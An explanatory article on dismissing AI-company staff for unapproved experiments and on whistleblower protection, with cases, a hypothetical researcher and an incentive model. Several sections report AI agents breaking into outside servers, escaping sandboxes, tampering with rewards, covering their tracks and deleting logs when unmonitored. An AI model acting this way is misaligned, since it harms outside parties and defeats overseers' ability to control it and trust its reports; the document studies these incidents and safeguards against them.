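# Dismissal for unauthorised AI work, and whistleblowing in AI companies

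## What counts as unauthorised work in an AI company

Unauthorised work in an AI company is an experiment, training run, system change or test done without the approval the company's rules require. Companies discipline and sometimes dismiss staff for it. People also call deliberate damage and passing information to outsiders "unauthorised", and using one word for such different conduct causes much of the confusion over dismissals in the AI industry.

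Accusations of unauthorised work in AI companies can involve conduct as different as an intern damaging training runs (the long computations that produce a model) and a safety researcher talking to an outside evaluator through an unapproved channel. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for malicious interference with an AI project, as Zilber reported in *TikTok owner fires intern who ‘maliciously interfered’ with AI project*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The case involved an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and the researchers dispute OpenAI's account.

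No one argues that interns should be allowed to wreck a colleague's training run, so the questions in the intern's case are whether the intern did it and how bad the damage was. Almost everything is open in the researcher's case: whether a rule forbade the conversation, whether the evaluator already had permission to see the material, whether the public benefited, and whether the conversation was the company's real reason for acting.

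### What staff need approval for

AI companies publish few of their internal rules, so outsiders have to infer them from whistleblowing policies, the safety frameworks that some laws now require, and what companies write after something goes wrong.

The tightest controls seem to sit around model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists approval by more than one person and detailed logging among the controls on access to them. Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reported that it had reduced the number of accounts, human and automated, with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. (Anthropic makes the Claude models.)

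Staff may also need permission to use computing time, but the published rules on this are limited. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) classes the use of company resources "for personal purposes" as theft. This plainly covers mining cryptocurrency on a cluster overnight, but not so obviously running a safety test on the same cluster without the team lead's agreement.

Companies also control changes to what models learn from. In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for roughly a month. These environments are the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards during training. Staff flagged more than 10% of them for problems ranging from broken tasks to rewards a model could win by cheating, and each repaired environment needed a new certification before it could be used in another run. A researcher who slipped an uncertified environment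 into a run after that would be breaking a rule with an obvious purpose.

The most detailed published rules are for tests that involve the internet. Anthropic now asks outside partners who test its models' hacking ability to use a sealed computing environment with no internet access by default, to verify the seal before every evaluation, and to state in every prompt which targets and actions are in scope. It says it follows the same practices. Rules about tests on real people are much harder to find. OpenAI's policy treats misuse of user data as misconduct, but its list of examples doesn't include experiments on people.

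OpenAI is more explicit about outside contact. Its examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosure to third parties, using unapproved communication channels, and taking documents out of its IT systems "unless protected by law". A research paper that revealed internal results without clearance would presumably fall under the same heading as a leak. On the web page accompanying the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising a concern from revealing a trade secret. Revealing trade secrets is still forbidden, except where the law gives staff a right to make a protected disclosure, meaning a report for which their employer may not punish them.

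Outsiders can read little more than that, and some of it is recent. *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, compared eight AI companies in November 2025, when Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy. Anthropic published a partial policy the next month, covering only suspected breaches of its own safety commitments, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish these policies. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

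Even the most comprehensive policy mainly covers how to report a problem. Outsiders mostly cannot learn who approves an experiment, how large a run has to be before it needs approval, or what normally happens to someone who skips that step. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) includes OpenAI's statement that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Those policies may be clear. The published document mentions security policies and employee handbooks, which presumably contain the details.

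### Five kinds of conduct

It helps to separate unapproved experiments, unreviewed product changes, sabotage, unapproved disclosures, and open objections or refusals, because they differ in who can get hurt and in what evidence an employer or court would need.

An unapproved experiment is a run or test done without permission to learn something. Who it endangers depends almost entirely on which systems and data it can reach. A test on an isolated machine uses some of the company's computing time and perhaps delays a colleague. The same test with an open internet connection can reach strangers' computers, and a test on customer records puts customers at risk. To prove the offence, a company needs the rule in force that day, logs that tie the run to a person, and evidence that nobody approved it. It probably also needs to show what the person knew. OpenAI's policy treats breaches of the company's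 own AI safety policies as misconduct when they are intentional, so a researcher who honestly misread the approval rules would have a defence.

An unreviewed change to a product deserves separate treatment, even when the person making it also thinks of it as an experiment, because it reaches users at once. The best-known example comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In May 2025, at around 3:15 in the morning, somebody edited the prompt (the standing instructions) of its chatbot Grok, which then began answering unrelated questions from X users with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that the edit broke its internal policies and that whoever made it had bypassed the existing code review, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. xAI did not say what happened to the people responsible, as Engadget noted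 in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Software teams normally keep a history of who changed what, so the evidence in such a case ought to be good, although it is harder to establish motive from that history.

Sabotage is deliberate damage to an employer's systems or research. It harms the employer, the colleagues whose results become worthless, and possibly users, if a corrupted model is released. Intent is hard to prove because a careless experiment can crash a cluster and cause the same damage as sabotage. Lack of approval does not prove intent by itself, so an investigator has to look for other evidence, such as concealment, repetition after a warning, or code that has no use except to break something.

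An unapproved disclosure passes information to someone whom the company's rules do not allow to have it. It can expose trade secrets, compromise users' privacy, or harm the public by revealing a security hole, but it can also help the public by revealing a danger that the company is keeping quiet about. Proving such a disclosure requires showing exactly what was shared, whether it was confidential, and what the recipient was already allowed to see. Permission is harder to establish when the recipient is a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that the company invites to examine its models or safety measures, so contact alone does not prove a breach. One of the three OpenAI researchers, Tomek Korbak, says OpenAI told him that he lost his job over how he communicated with the evaluator METR, but he also says that talking to METR *was* his job, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI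 defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

An open objection or refusal, such as saying that a launch is unsafe or declining to work on it, differs from the other items on this list because the person evades no approval and hides nothing. It is included because an employer may treat it as insubordination, or may dislike it and find some other ground for dismissal. The objector is usually the person most at risk, though refusing a safety task can hurt others. The evidence that matters is a dated record of what the employee said, to whom, and what the employer did next. A former xAI engineer has sued in California, claiming that the company dismissed him after he repeatedly raised concerns about Grok's safety and discriminatory bias, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. His allegation does not yet establish why he lost the job.

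OpenAI promises not to punish staff for "refusing to participate in misconduct". Its policy defines misconduct as conduct that breaks a law, regulation or company policy, or creates a workplace health and safety risk. An employee who considers a launch reckless, even though it is lawful and within company policy, may raise the concern under the policy's protection. However, the promise does not seem to cover refusing to help with the launch.

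### Reporting, retaliation and pretext

Whistleblowing is when someone with inside knowledge reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to a person or body able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. An internal channel is any route within the organisation, such as a manager, a hotline, a compliance office or a board committee. At OpenAI, staff can go to a manager, to the compliance, legal or personnel departments, or to an anonymous hotline. The compliance team reviews AI safety concerns with subject experts and can pass them up to senior leadership or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The review is meant to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI does not regard it as a formal investigation. An employee may therefore find that those people already have the information and have decided to go ahead.

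Staff may also report outside the company without telling it first, but only to certain recipients. The outside authorities that OpenAI names are regulators, law enforcement, Congress and the California Attorney General, all of which are public bodies. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR are not among them. An employee can therefore breach confidentiality by sending METR a document that would be a protected report if sent to a regulator.

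Retaliation is punishing a worker for making a report or raising a concern. OpenAI's definition ranges from dismissal and demotion to a pattern of isolating someone, and it excludes "honest feedback or performance management". The exclusion is reasonable, but it will lead to many disputes because a bad review after a complaint can be either honest feedback or retaliation.

Most US workers are employed at will, which means their employer may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid, or without stating a reason. The employer generally does not have to prove that an employee broke a rule. An employee who wants a remedy usually has to show that the real reason was a forbidden one, so these cases depend on whether the employer's stated reason was a pretext, meaning that it was not the real one. A stated reason can be true and still be a pretext, because someone who broke a rule may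 have been dismissed for something else. The usual signs of pretext are the timing of the dismissal, changing explanations, and colleagues who broke the same rule but kept their jobs.

### Staff who break rules and agents that exceed instructions

Most of the "unauthorised" incidents that made the news in 2026 involved AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own for an extended period, rather than employees breaking rules. KJZZ reported that over the summer OpenAI's agents hacked into companies, messaged one another without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. In a follow-up letter to the company, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, noted that by Anthropic's own account the earliest incident dated from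 April and went undetected for about three months.

An AI agent can't be dismissed or breach an employment contract, so the company that built or ran it is responsible when it goes beyond its instructions. The useful evidence is the agent's transcripts, the configuration of the test and the wording of the prompt. In the Anthropic incidents, people had told the models that they had no internet access, but someone had mistakenly left the connection open. Anthropic now recommends phrasing such limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the environment, which can be wrong. Whether an agent's action counts as unauthorised therefore depends partly on how carefully a person wrote its instructions.

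Anthropic found that human reviewers also made mistakes in these episodes, dismissing some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. They made this error within an approved process, not by going around it. If an employee chose to run an agent with weakened safeguards and without permission, that unapproved experiment would be a separate problem from the agent's actions. Anthropic says it is building controls to stop staff from running agents with weakened safeguards by accident.

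The agent incidents also give reason to doubt that approved work is safe. Anthropic's tests were official, and the company wrote in its later assessment that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Some arguments about dismissal treat this as a reason for stricter approval, and others as a reason to doubt the approvers' judgment.

### An invented case

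Suppose Mara, a researcher at a frontier developer, suspects that a model due for launch behaves worse when it isn't monitored. Company rules require approval for any test with the monitor off. On a Saturday, without asking for approval, she turns the monitor off and runs the model on 300 tasks on an isolated cluster. The model deletes the log of its actions in twelve of them.

So far this is an unapproved experiment. It used some computing time, and the company can easily prove it from the job records. The company could fairly say she was lucky, since other people have wrongly believed that a test environment was sealed. If she had switched the monitor off in the live product to gather more data, she would have made an unreviewed change and put users at risk without their knowledge. If she had corrupted the model's saved files, forcing a delay to the launch, that would have been sabotage,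 whatever she thought of the launch.

On Monday Mara tells her manager. Under a policy like OpenAI's this is a good-faith report, and the company may not punish her for making it. But she is also admitting that she ran the test behind her concern, and OpenAI's policy contains no promise to overlook that. The manager thanks her and says the launch date won't change. Mara then declines to put her name to the safety summary for the launch. Her position is stronger if the summary is false in a way that breaks company policy, because she is then refusing to take part in misconduct, than if it is only more optimistic than she would like.

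On Wednesday she sends the twelve transcripts to an acquaintance at a third-party evaluator, which her company has hired to examine a different model. This is an unapproved disclosure, even though the recipient is friendly, expert and already under contract. OpenAI's policy would have let her send the same transcripts to the California Attorney General without telling anyone else, though the evaluator would probably understand them faster.

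On Friday the company dismisses her for breaching its security policy, which she did. But if a colleague ran a similar test in the spring and only got a reminder email, Saturday's experiment is unlikely to be the real reason. It would still be unclear whether the company dismissed her over Wednesday's disclosure or Monday's refusal, because the two cases look the same from the outside.

People hold three views on what the company should have done. Some think dismissal protects safety, because people follow approval rules only when they expect to lose something by ignoring them, and a company cannot tell in advance which rule-breaker has judged the danger correctly. Others think outside speech needs protection, because Mara's manager had a launch to defend and the public had no other way to hear about the deleted logs. A third group thinks an independent recipient would work better than dismissal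 or protected speech alone. If a body outside the company's management had the right to receive confidential material and the expertise to understand it, Mara could have taken the transcripts there on Wednesday, and the company could still have disciplined her for what she did on Saturday.

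## The case for dismissing staff who act without approval

Mara's employer could defend her dismissal even if her test hurt nobody. A single researcher working with a powerful model can now damage companies that have nothing to do with the research, and Mara couldn't be sure that Saturday that her test wouldn't do so. The employer can add that its secrets are worth stealing, that researchers need colleagues they can trust with those secrets, and that an approval rule with an exception for good intentions would stop almost nobody. These are good reasons to have the rule but weaker reasons for dismissal, because a company has milder ways to enforce a rule and harsh punishment may teach staff to keep quiet about their mistakes.

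### Harm to people outside the company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full administrative (root) control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also reached credentials and some internal data.

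The team that lost control of its agents was doing official work, and an employer can infer that one person working alone, with nobody checking the setup, would probably do worse.

Protections are also weakest in research. Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to learn what it can do without them. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company later simulated the same kind of test and planted tempting targets around the hardest tasks. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model, running without production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while the newer Astra model never did. OpenAI designed these tests to provoke bad behaviour, so 56% is not the risk of an ordinary experiment. But if a researcher runs a model without safeguards on a machine she wrongly believes is sealed,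 little except the model's own restraint protects outsiders.

Anthropic similarly found that its own tests had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when they needed several. Its computing clusters now block outbound traffic by default, and an automated classifier detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. An employee who sets up a private run outside the approved tools might lose some of these protections without realising it.

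The company has also published an experiment that shows why the setup matters. It deliberately trained a model on 80 practice environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. The model then tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked outside infrastructure, tampered with its own reward function and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. These actions had no real-world effects because another language model simulated the result of each one. A researcher who repeated the training alone and gave the model real tools would be studying the same scientific question but putting other people's servers at risk.

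Requiring approval also lets a company control when work happens. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped many research jobs and let each one restart only when it met new security requirements, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also expanded its monitoring. When the system raises its most serious type of alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false positive. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. These delays and costs give an impatient researcher a motive to start work without approval, and a pause doesn't work if people restart jobs whenever they feel ready.

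Approval doesn't make work safe, as the agent incidents showed, and approved arrangements can have gaps that last a long time. Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A narrower version of the employer's argument still holds: review catches some dangerous setups, and a person who skips it takes that chance of protection away from people who never agreed to the risk.

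### What an insider can steal

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded confidential files about Google's AI chips, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training models, to his personal cloud account. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that he uploaded more than 1,000 files between May 2022 and May 2023, while pursuing business opportunities in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government, but the seven convictions for trade-secret theft stand.

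In a more recent case, which remains unproven, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, in October 2026 over an audio recorder that staff had found behind a television in an executive conference room. The authorities have not publicly established that any foreign government was involved, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*.

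Neither man resembles a safety researcher who runs an unapproved test, but employers cite theft because a security team sees what someone did long before it learns why. Someone who copies model weights to a private machine for a weekend safety test leaves much the same trace as someone who copies them for a competitor, and an outside hacker could steal either copy just as easily. A US definition of insider risk, quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), covers people who use their access to do harm "wittingly or unwittingly".

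This argument is strongest when the unapproved work involves weights, designs or credentials. It is weak when an experiment copies nothing and stays on an isolated machine, and a company that calls every breach a security matter is applying the argument too broadly.

### Colleagues who can keep secrets

Safety researchers need to know things that their company won't publish. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic shares the full text of its safety plans with all full-time employees but leaves parts out of the public version to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. For a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed the redacted passages to its technical employees and to METR, and asked METR and an internal review team whether the redactions were appropriate.

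Sharing the unredacted text widely among staff lets them notice when the public version is misleading, but it depends on their discretion. If they leak it, the company's obvious response is to show it to fewer employees, which leaves fewer people able to check its claims. A leak can therefore weaken safety work even when the leaked document harms nobody.

OpenAI defended its October dismissals by writing that its staff could not do their work without "a high degree of trust", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). The dismissed researchers appeal to trust for the opposite purpose, arguing that safe development requires researchers to work closely with one another and with independent experts in an environment of trust, as The Indian Express reported. Both claims are plausible, but neither is enough to decide a particular case. "Breach of trust" can mean sending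 someone a secret file or embarrassing a manager, so an employer who relies on the phrase still has to say what the person did.

### Why good intentions aren't enough

Punishing only the people who meant harm would miss most of those who cause accidents. Good intentions are also a poor basis for approval, which has to happen before the experiment, when everyone's intentions sound good.

Small risks also add up across a large staff. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 researchers each run one unapproved test a year, and that each test has a 1% chance of reaching an outside system. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one test reaches an outside system is about 87%. Each researcher can truthfully say that her own test was 99% safe, but she doesn't see the combined risk, which is a good reason to have someone review all the tests together.

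The rule should therefore apply to everyone, but that doesn't mean everyone who breaks it should lose their job. Speed limits also apply to all drivers, and most drivers caught speeding pay a fine and are allowed to keep driving.

### From a reminder to a lawsuit

The mildest response is a conversation, a written warning, some retraining, and perhaps an order to fix any problems the person caused. This suits someone who misunderstood the rule and now understands it. A company can also remove access to the computing cluster, model weights or customer data, which directly prevents a repeat and leaves the person employed. However, some researchers can't do most of their job without the cluster.

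Suspension lets the employer keep someone away from its systems while it reads the logs, and bring them back if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. Dismissal is much harder to undo. It removes the person for good and warns other staff, but the company also loses an expert, and often its best witness to what happened. The company can also sue after a dismissal, but this makes sense mainly when it wants compensation or needs a court to stop someone using stolen material. A lawsuit would be a disproportionate response to a few hours of unauthorised computer use.

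Intent, harm, concealment, repetition and self-report should decide between them. For comparison, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, publishes the factors it weighs when someone breaks its rules. The factors in its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) include whether the violation was inadvertent or deliberate, the person's experience and responsibility, their attitude, and the danger to others that they should have foreseen.

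Foreseeable harm is a better test than actual harm, which depends heavily on luck. Two researchers might leave the same network connection open, and only one of their models might find it. If the company dismisses that model's researcher and sends the other a reminder, it is mostly punishing bad luck. Judging both by what they should have foreseen treats them alike, although the unlucky one will have more to repair.

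Mara meant to turn the monitor off but not to hurt anyone, and her employer should ask separately whether she knew that the rule applied. Concealment and repetition are more informative, because they help to show whether a milder response would work. A warning will probably work for someone who made one mistake and told her manager on Monday, but probably not for someone who has already been warned or who deleted the job records. On this approach, Saturday's test alone would justify giving Mara a warning and perhaps removing her access, but her employer would need Wednesday's disclosure to make a serious case for dismissal.

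### When punishment makes people hide mistakes

The main objection to dismissal is that it can make the company less safe. A researcher who accidentally leaves a connection open may be the only person who knows. If she expects to lose her job for admitting it, she has a strong reason to close the connection and say nothing. The company then can't check whether anything got out, warn the people affected or fix the setup that made the mistake easy.

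Axios reported that OpenAI acknowledged some signals could have triggered an earlier response to the Hugging Face attack. Those signals came from agents, not employees, but a company that wants early warnings shouldn't scare off the people who might provide them.

Accident researchers, mainly in aviation and medicine, have worked on this problem for decades. Their usual answer is a "just culture", a term the psychologist James Reason helped to popularise in the 1990s. In a just culture, people can report errors without fearing punishment for ordinary mistakes, but everyone understands that recklessness and deliberate harm remain punishable. A common test is whether someone else with the same training could easily have made the same mistake in the same situation. If so, punishing the individual won't achieve much, and the organisation should look at the equipment, instructions or workload.

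The US Aviation Safety Reporting System puts part of this idea into practice. Since the mid-1970s, pilots, controllers, mechanics and others have been able to report safety problems, including their own violations, to NASA. The FAA, which regulates aviation and punishes violations, chose NASA to receive the reports because it expected people to report more to a third party. NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it has learned, and the FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

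The FAA may still learn of a violation in some other way and record it. However, it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

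NASA lists the same four limits on its website. It stamps the part of the form that carries the reporter's name and returns it to the reporter as proof. NASA keeps no copy, except in cases of accidents and crimes.

The scheme excuses only people who promptly report honest mistakes. It would not cover Mara, who reported promptly but had turned the monitor off on purpose.

### The arithmetic of owning up

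Suppose a purely self-interested worker has broken a rule by accident and nobody has noticed. Let *p* be the chance that the company finds out without her help, *F* the penalty if it does, and *R* the penalty if she reports herself. Her expected penalty is *pF* if she stays silent and *R* if she reports, so she reports only if *R* is less than *pF*.

If *p* = 0.3 and *F* = 100, where 100 stands for dismissal, her expected penalty for staying silent is 30, so *R* has to be under 30 for her to report. A reprimand worth 10 would persuade her to report, but a suspension worth 50 would not, even though it is only half as bad as the dismissal she faces if caught. If the company dismisses people whether or not they come forward, *R* is 100 and reporting is never better for her than staying silent.

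Better logging lets an employer punish more mildly and hear about more mistakes. If it raises *p* to 0.8, the expected penalty for staying silent is 80, and the worker would now report and accept the suspension. The company could even halve the penalty for people it catches, to 50, and she would still report if the penalty for reporting were below 40.

AI companies seem to be moving in this direction. Anthropic says it used to review only a sample of transcripts after the fact for most high-risk evaluations. According to the Office of Rep. Casar, it began its wider review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people as well as models. This should make an employee's unapproved test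 much harder to miss.

The formula also implies that harsher punishment for people who are caught encourages reporting, as long as those who come forward still get the low penalty. If *F* rises to 200 while *p* stays at 0.3, the expected penalty for staying silent rises to 60. The objection to harsh punishment is therefore about how the company treats people who report.

But workers may not believe the promise. Suppose our worker thinks there is a 25% chance that the company will ignore her report and impose the full penalty anyway. With *R* at 10 and *F* at 100, her expected penalty for reporting is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 100 = 32.5, which is more than the 30 she expects from silence. If she thinks the company is more likely to break its word than to catch her, no reduction in the penalty for reporting will persuade her to report. One visible dismissal of somebody who came forward could make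 a whole department distrust the promise that much.

NASA's role in aviation largely removes this worry. A pilot's report doesn't identify her to the FAA, so reporting doesn't make her more likely to be caught. If a recorded violation without a penalty does her 10 units of harm, and her chance of being caught is 0.3, her expected harm is 0.3 × 10 = 3 if she reports, against 30 if she stays silent. A company where reports go to the boss can't offer protection this good. Eisenbraun asked in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* whether immunity was the vital provision of the scheme. In this simple model it is, because without the waiver a pilot's expected harm is 30 whether she reports or not.

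Unlike the workers in the model, many real workers would report because they feel responsible for whoever might get hurt, and few know the value of *p*. Dismissal is also much worse for someone whose visa depends on the job. The model leaves out the harm that delay does to the public, and it treats *p* as fixed even though a worker can lower it by deleting logs. If deletion cuts *p* from 0.3 to 0.1, the penalty has to triple to 300 to deter silence as much as before. Few employers can impose a penalty three times as bad as dismissal, so it makes more sense to store the logs where staff can't edit them.

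### Where leniency stops

The employer can accept nearly all of this and still defend dismissal for deliberate breaches. Reducing the penalty for self-reporting works well for accidents, which nobody plans, but it also makes people more willing to commit planned breaches. With the original numbers, a researcher who wants to run a forbidden test faces an average penalty of 30. If she can run it, report it the next morning and receive a penalty of only 10, she will go ahead whenever the result is worth more than 10 to her. The FAA avoids this by limiting its waiver to inadvertent violations, and OpenAI draws a similar line when it promises to be forgiving of good-faith mistakes.

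A company that punishes staff less when they report breaches does so to get information. An employee who hides a breach withholds that information, so the leniency doesn't cover her either. Dismissing her doesn't discourage honest reports, provided that colleagues can see she lost her job for hiding the breach.

That condition is hard to meet, because people who run unapproved experiments usually do so deliberately but may have thought that the rule didn't apply or that their manager had agreed. The FAA tells pilots in advance what they must do, and by when, to avoid a penalty, and NASA gives them a receipt for their reports. An AI researcher whose employer promises only to forgive good-faith mistakes has to guess whether hers will count as one.

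## The case for protecting staff who warn outsiders

Forgiving honest mistakes helps a company learn about dangers it has missed, but it doesn't help an employee whose managers already know about a danger and have decided to accept it. She may have only outsiders left to tell, and supporters of whistleblower protection argue that outsiders often have no other way to learn of the danger.

Early in 2023, for example, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology. Executives told staff at a meeting that April, but not the public or law enforcement, according to The New York Times' *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been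 right, but the public couldn't question their judgment until July 2024, when the newspaper published the story with the help of two people who spoke anonymously.

Much of what worries staff is legal. US Senator Grassley (2024) cited a Washington Post report in which OpenAI employees said the company had "squeezed" its safety testing of GPT-4o to meet a launch date. Hurrying a test isn't normally a crime, so a law that protects only reports of lawbreaking wouldn't help the employees who described it. Some newer AI statutes protect more than reports of lawbreaking.

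A company that reviews a complaint about its own product also has a stake in the answer. In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Even honest managers will find it hard to judge a complaint fairly when it could delay a model at such a moment. An employee who gives a warning risks her salary, her shares and perhaps her visa to protect strangers. Without protection, too few people will give warnings, even when they are clearly worth giving.

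### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner was on OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported, citing one person with knowledge of the situation, that the company had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information.

Aschenbrenner gave a much longer account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. He said that in 2023 he wrote a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors stealing model weights or research secrets. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The personnel department then gave him a formal warning for this. He said someone there told him it was racist to worry about Chinese Communist Party espionage.

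In 2024 a lawyer questioned Aschenbrenner about his views on AI, his team's loyalty to OpenAI and what he had done in November 2023, when the board briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* noted that he was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter calling for Altman's return. OpenAI also searched his digital records and found what it called a leak, a document of ideas about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback.

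He says colleagues shared such ideas all the time, and that he removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sharing the document. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027–2028. AGI means AI that can do anything a human brain can do. He didn't think the line was sensitive, because OpenAI had already announced a four-year planning horizon. The company also accused him of not being forthcoming, because he couldn't at first remember who had received the document.

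Aschenbrenner's most serious claim is that OpenAI told him the security memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told The New York Times that the company appreciated his concerns but that they "did not lead to his separation". According to CryptoSlate, she also disputed his account of the security incident, saying OpenAI had dealt with it and told its board about it before he joined. However, she was responding to a story about the 2023 hack, and a correction on Patel's page says that an incident once linked there was not the one Aschenbrenner meant. The two sides may have been describing different events.

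Aschenbrenner's account is detailed and includes some facts that don't flatter him, such as his lack of diplomacy and his poor memory of who had the document. But it gives only his side of private conversations. The few dozen former colleagues who he says found the dismissal "insane" had presumably heard the story from him.

If he is right, OpenAI dismissed him for sharing a document with outsiders, and punished him more heavily because he had earlier sent a memo to the board. The board is an internal channel, so a rule that protected only warnings to outsiders wouldn't have covered the memo. He shared the document with outsiders to ask for feedback, so he is an awkward example of someone punished for warning the public.

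An employer might answer that Aschenbrenner had simply lost an argument about security and kept reopening it. He partly accepts this. He told Patel that OpenAI had no obligation to keep him and could reasonably have said it no longer trusted him to follow the company line, but he objects that it gave a different reason.

### Equity in exchange for silence

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed an agreement that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to the passage quoted by Willison (2024). Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity (the shares they had already earned), which for many people was probably worth millions of dollars.

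Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then questioned whether he could have been unaware. It published a document from April 2023 showing that he had signed incorporation papers for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity, Business Insider reported. His signature doesn't prove that he had read every clause. But the threat could keep people quiet without being carried out, so the fact that OpenAI never took back equity isn't very reassuring.

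Aschenbrenner refused to sign and gave up equity worth close to $1 million. Unusually, he left just before his first shares were due to vest, so OpenAI was offering him something he had not yet earned. He thought paying for silence in a severance deal might be different from threatening to take away shares that somebody already owned. The distinction seems right from the employee's point of view, but it matters less to the public, who don't hear the warning in either case.

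OpenAI withdrew the policy on 23 May. According to NBC Los Angeles, it told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove the clause from its standard departure papers and to release former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual" (Quartz). In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had released a majority of past employees.

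The release didn't immediately free everyone to talk. In *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one former employee explained that OpenAI had released them from the promise not to criticise it but apparently not from the promise to keep the agreement secret. They mentioned the agreement only after asking the personnel department for permission and getting it, and someone less persistent might have said nothing.

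Agreements like this can also stop people talking to the government. On 1 July 2024 a letter on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers urged the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, to act against OpenAI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The SEC prohibits agreements that discourage people from reporting concerns to regulators. The letter followed a formal complaint and asked the SEC to review both the old agreements and OpenAI's efforts to fix them, as quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024). The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had made employees waive their federal right to compensation for whistleblowing, and wanted a fine for every improper agreement,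 according to Board Stewardship's *OpenAI Whistleblowers Urge SEC Investigation into Restrictive NDAs*.

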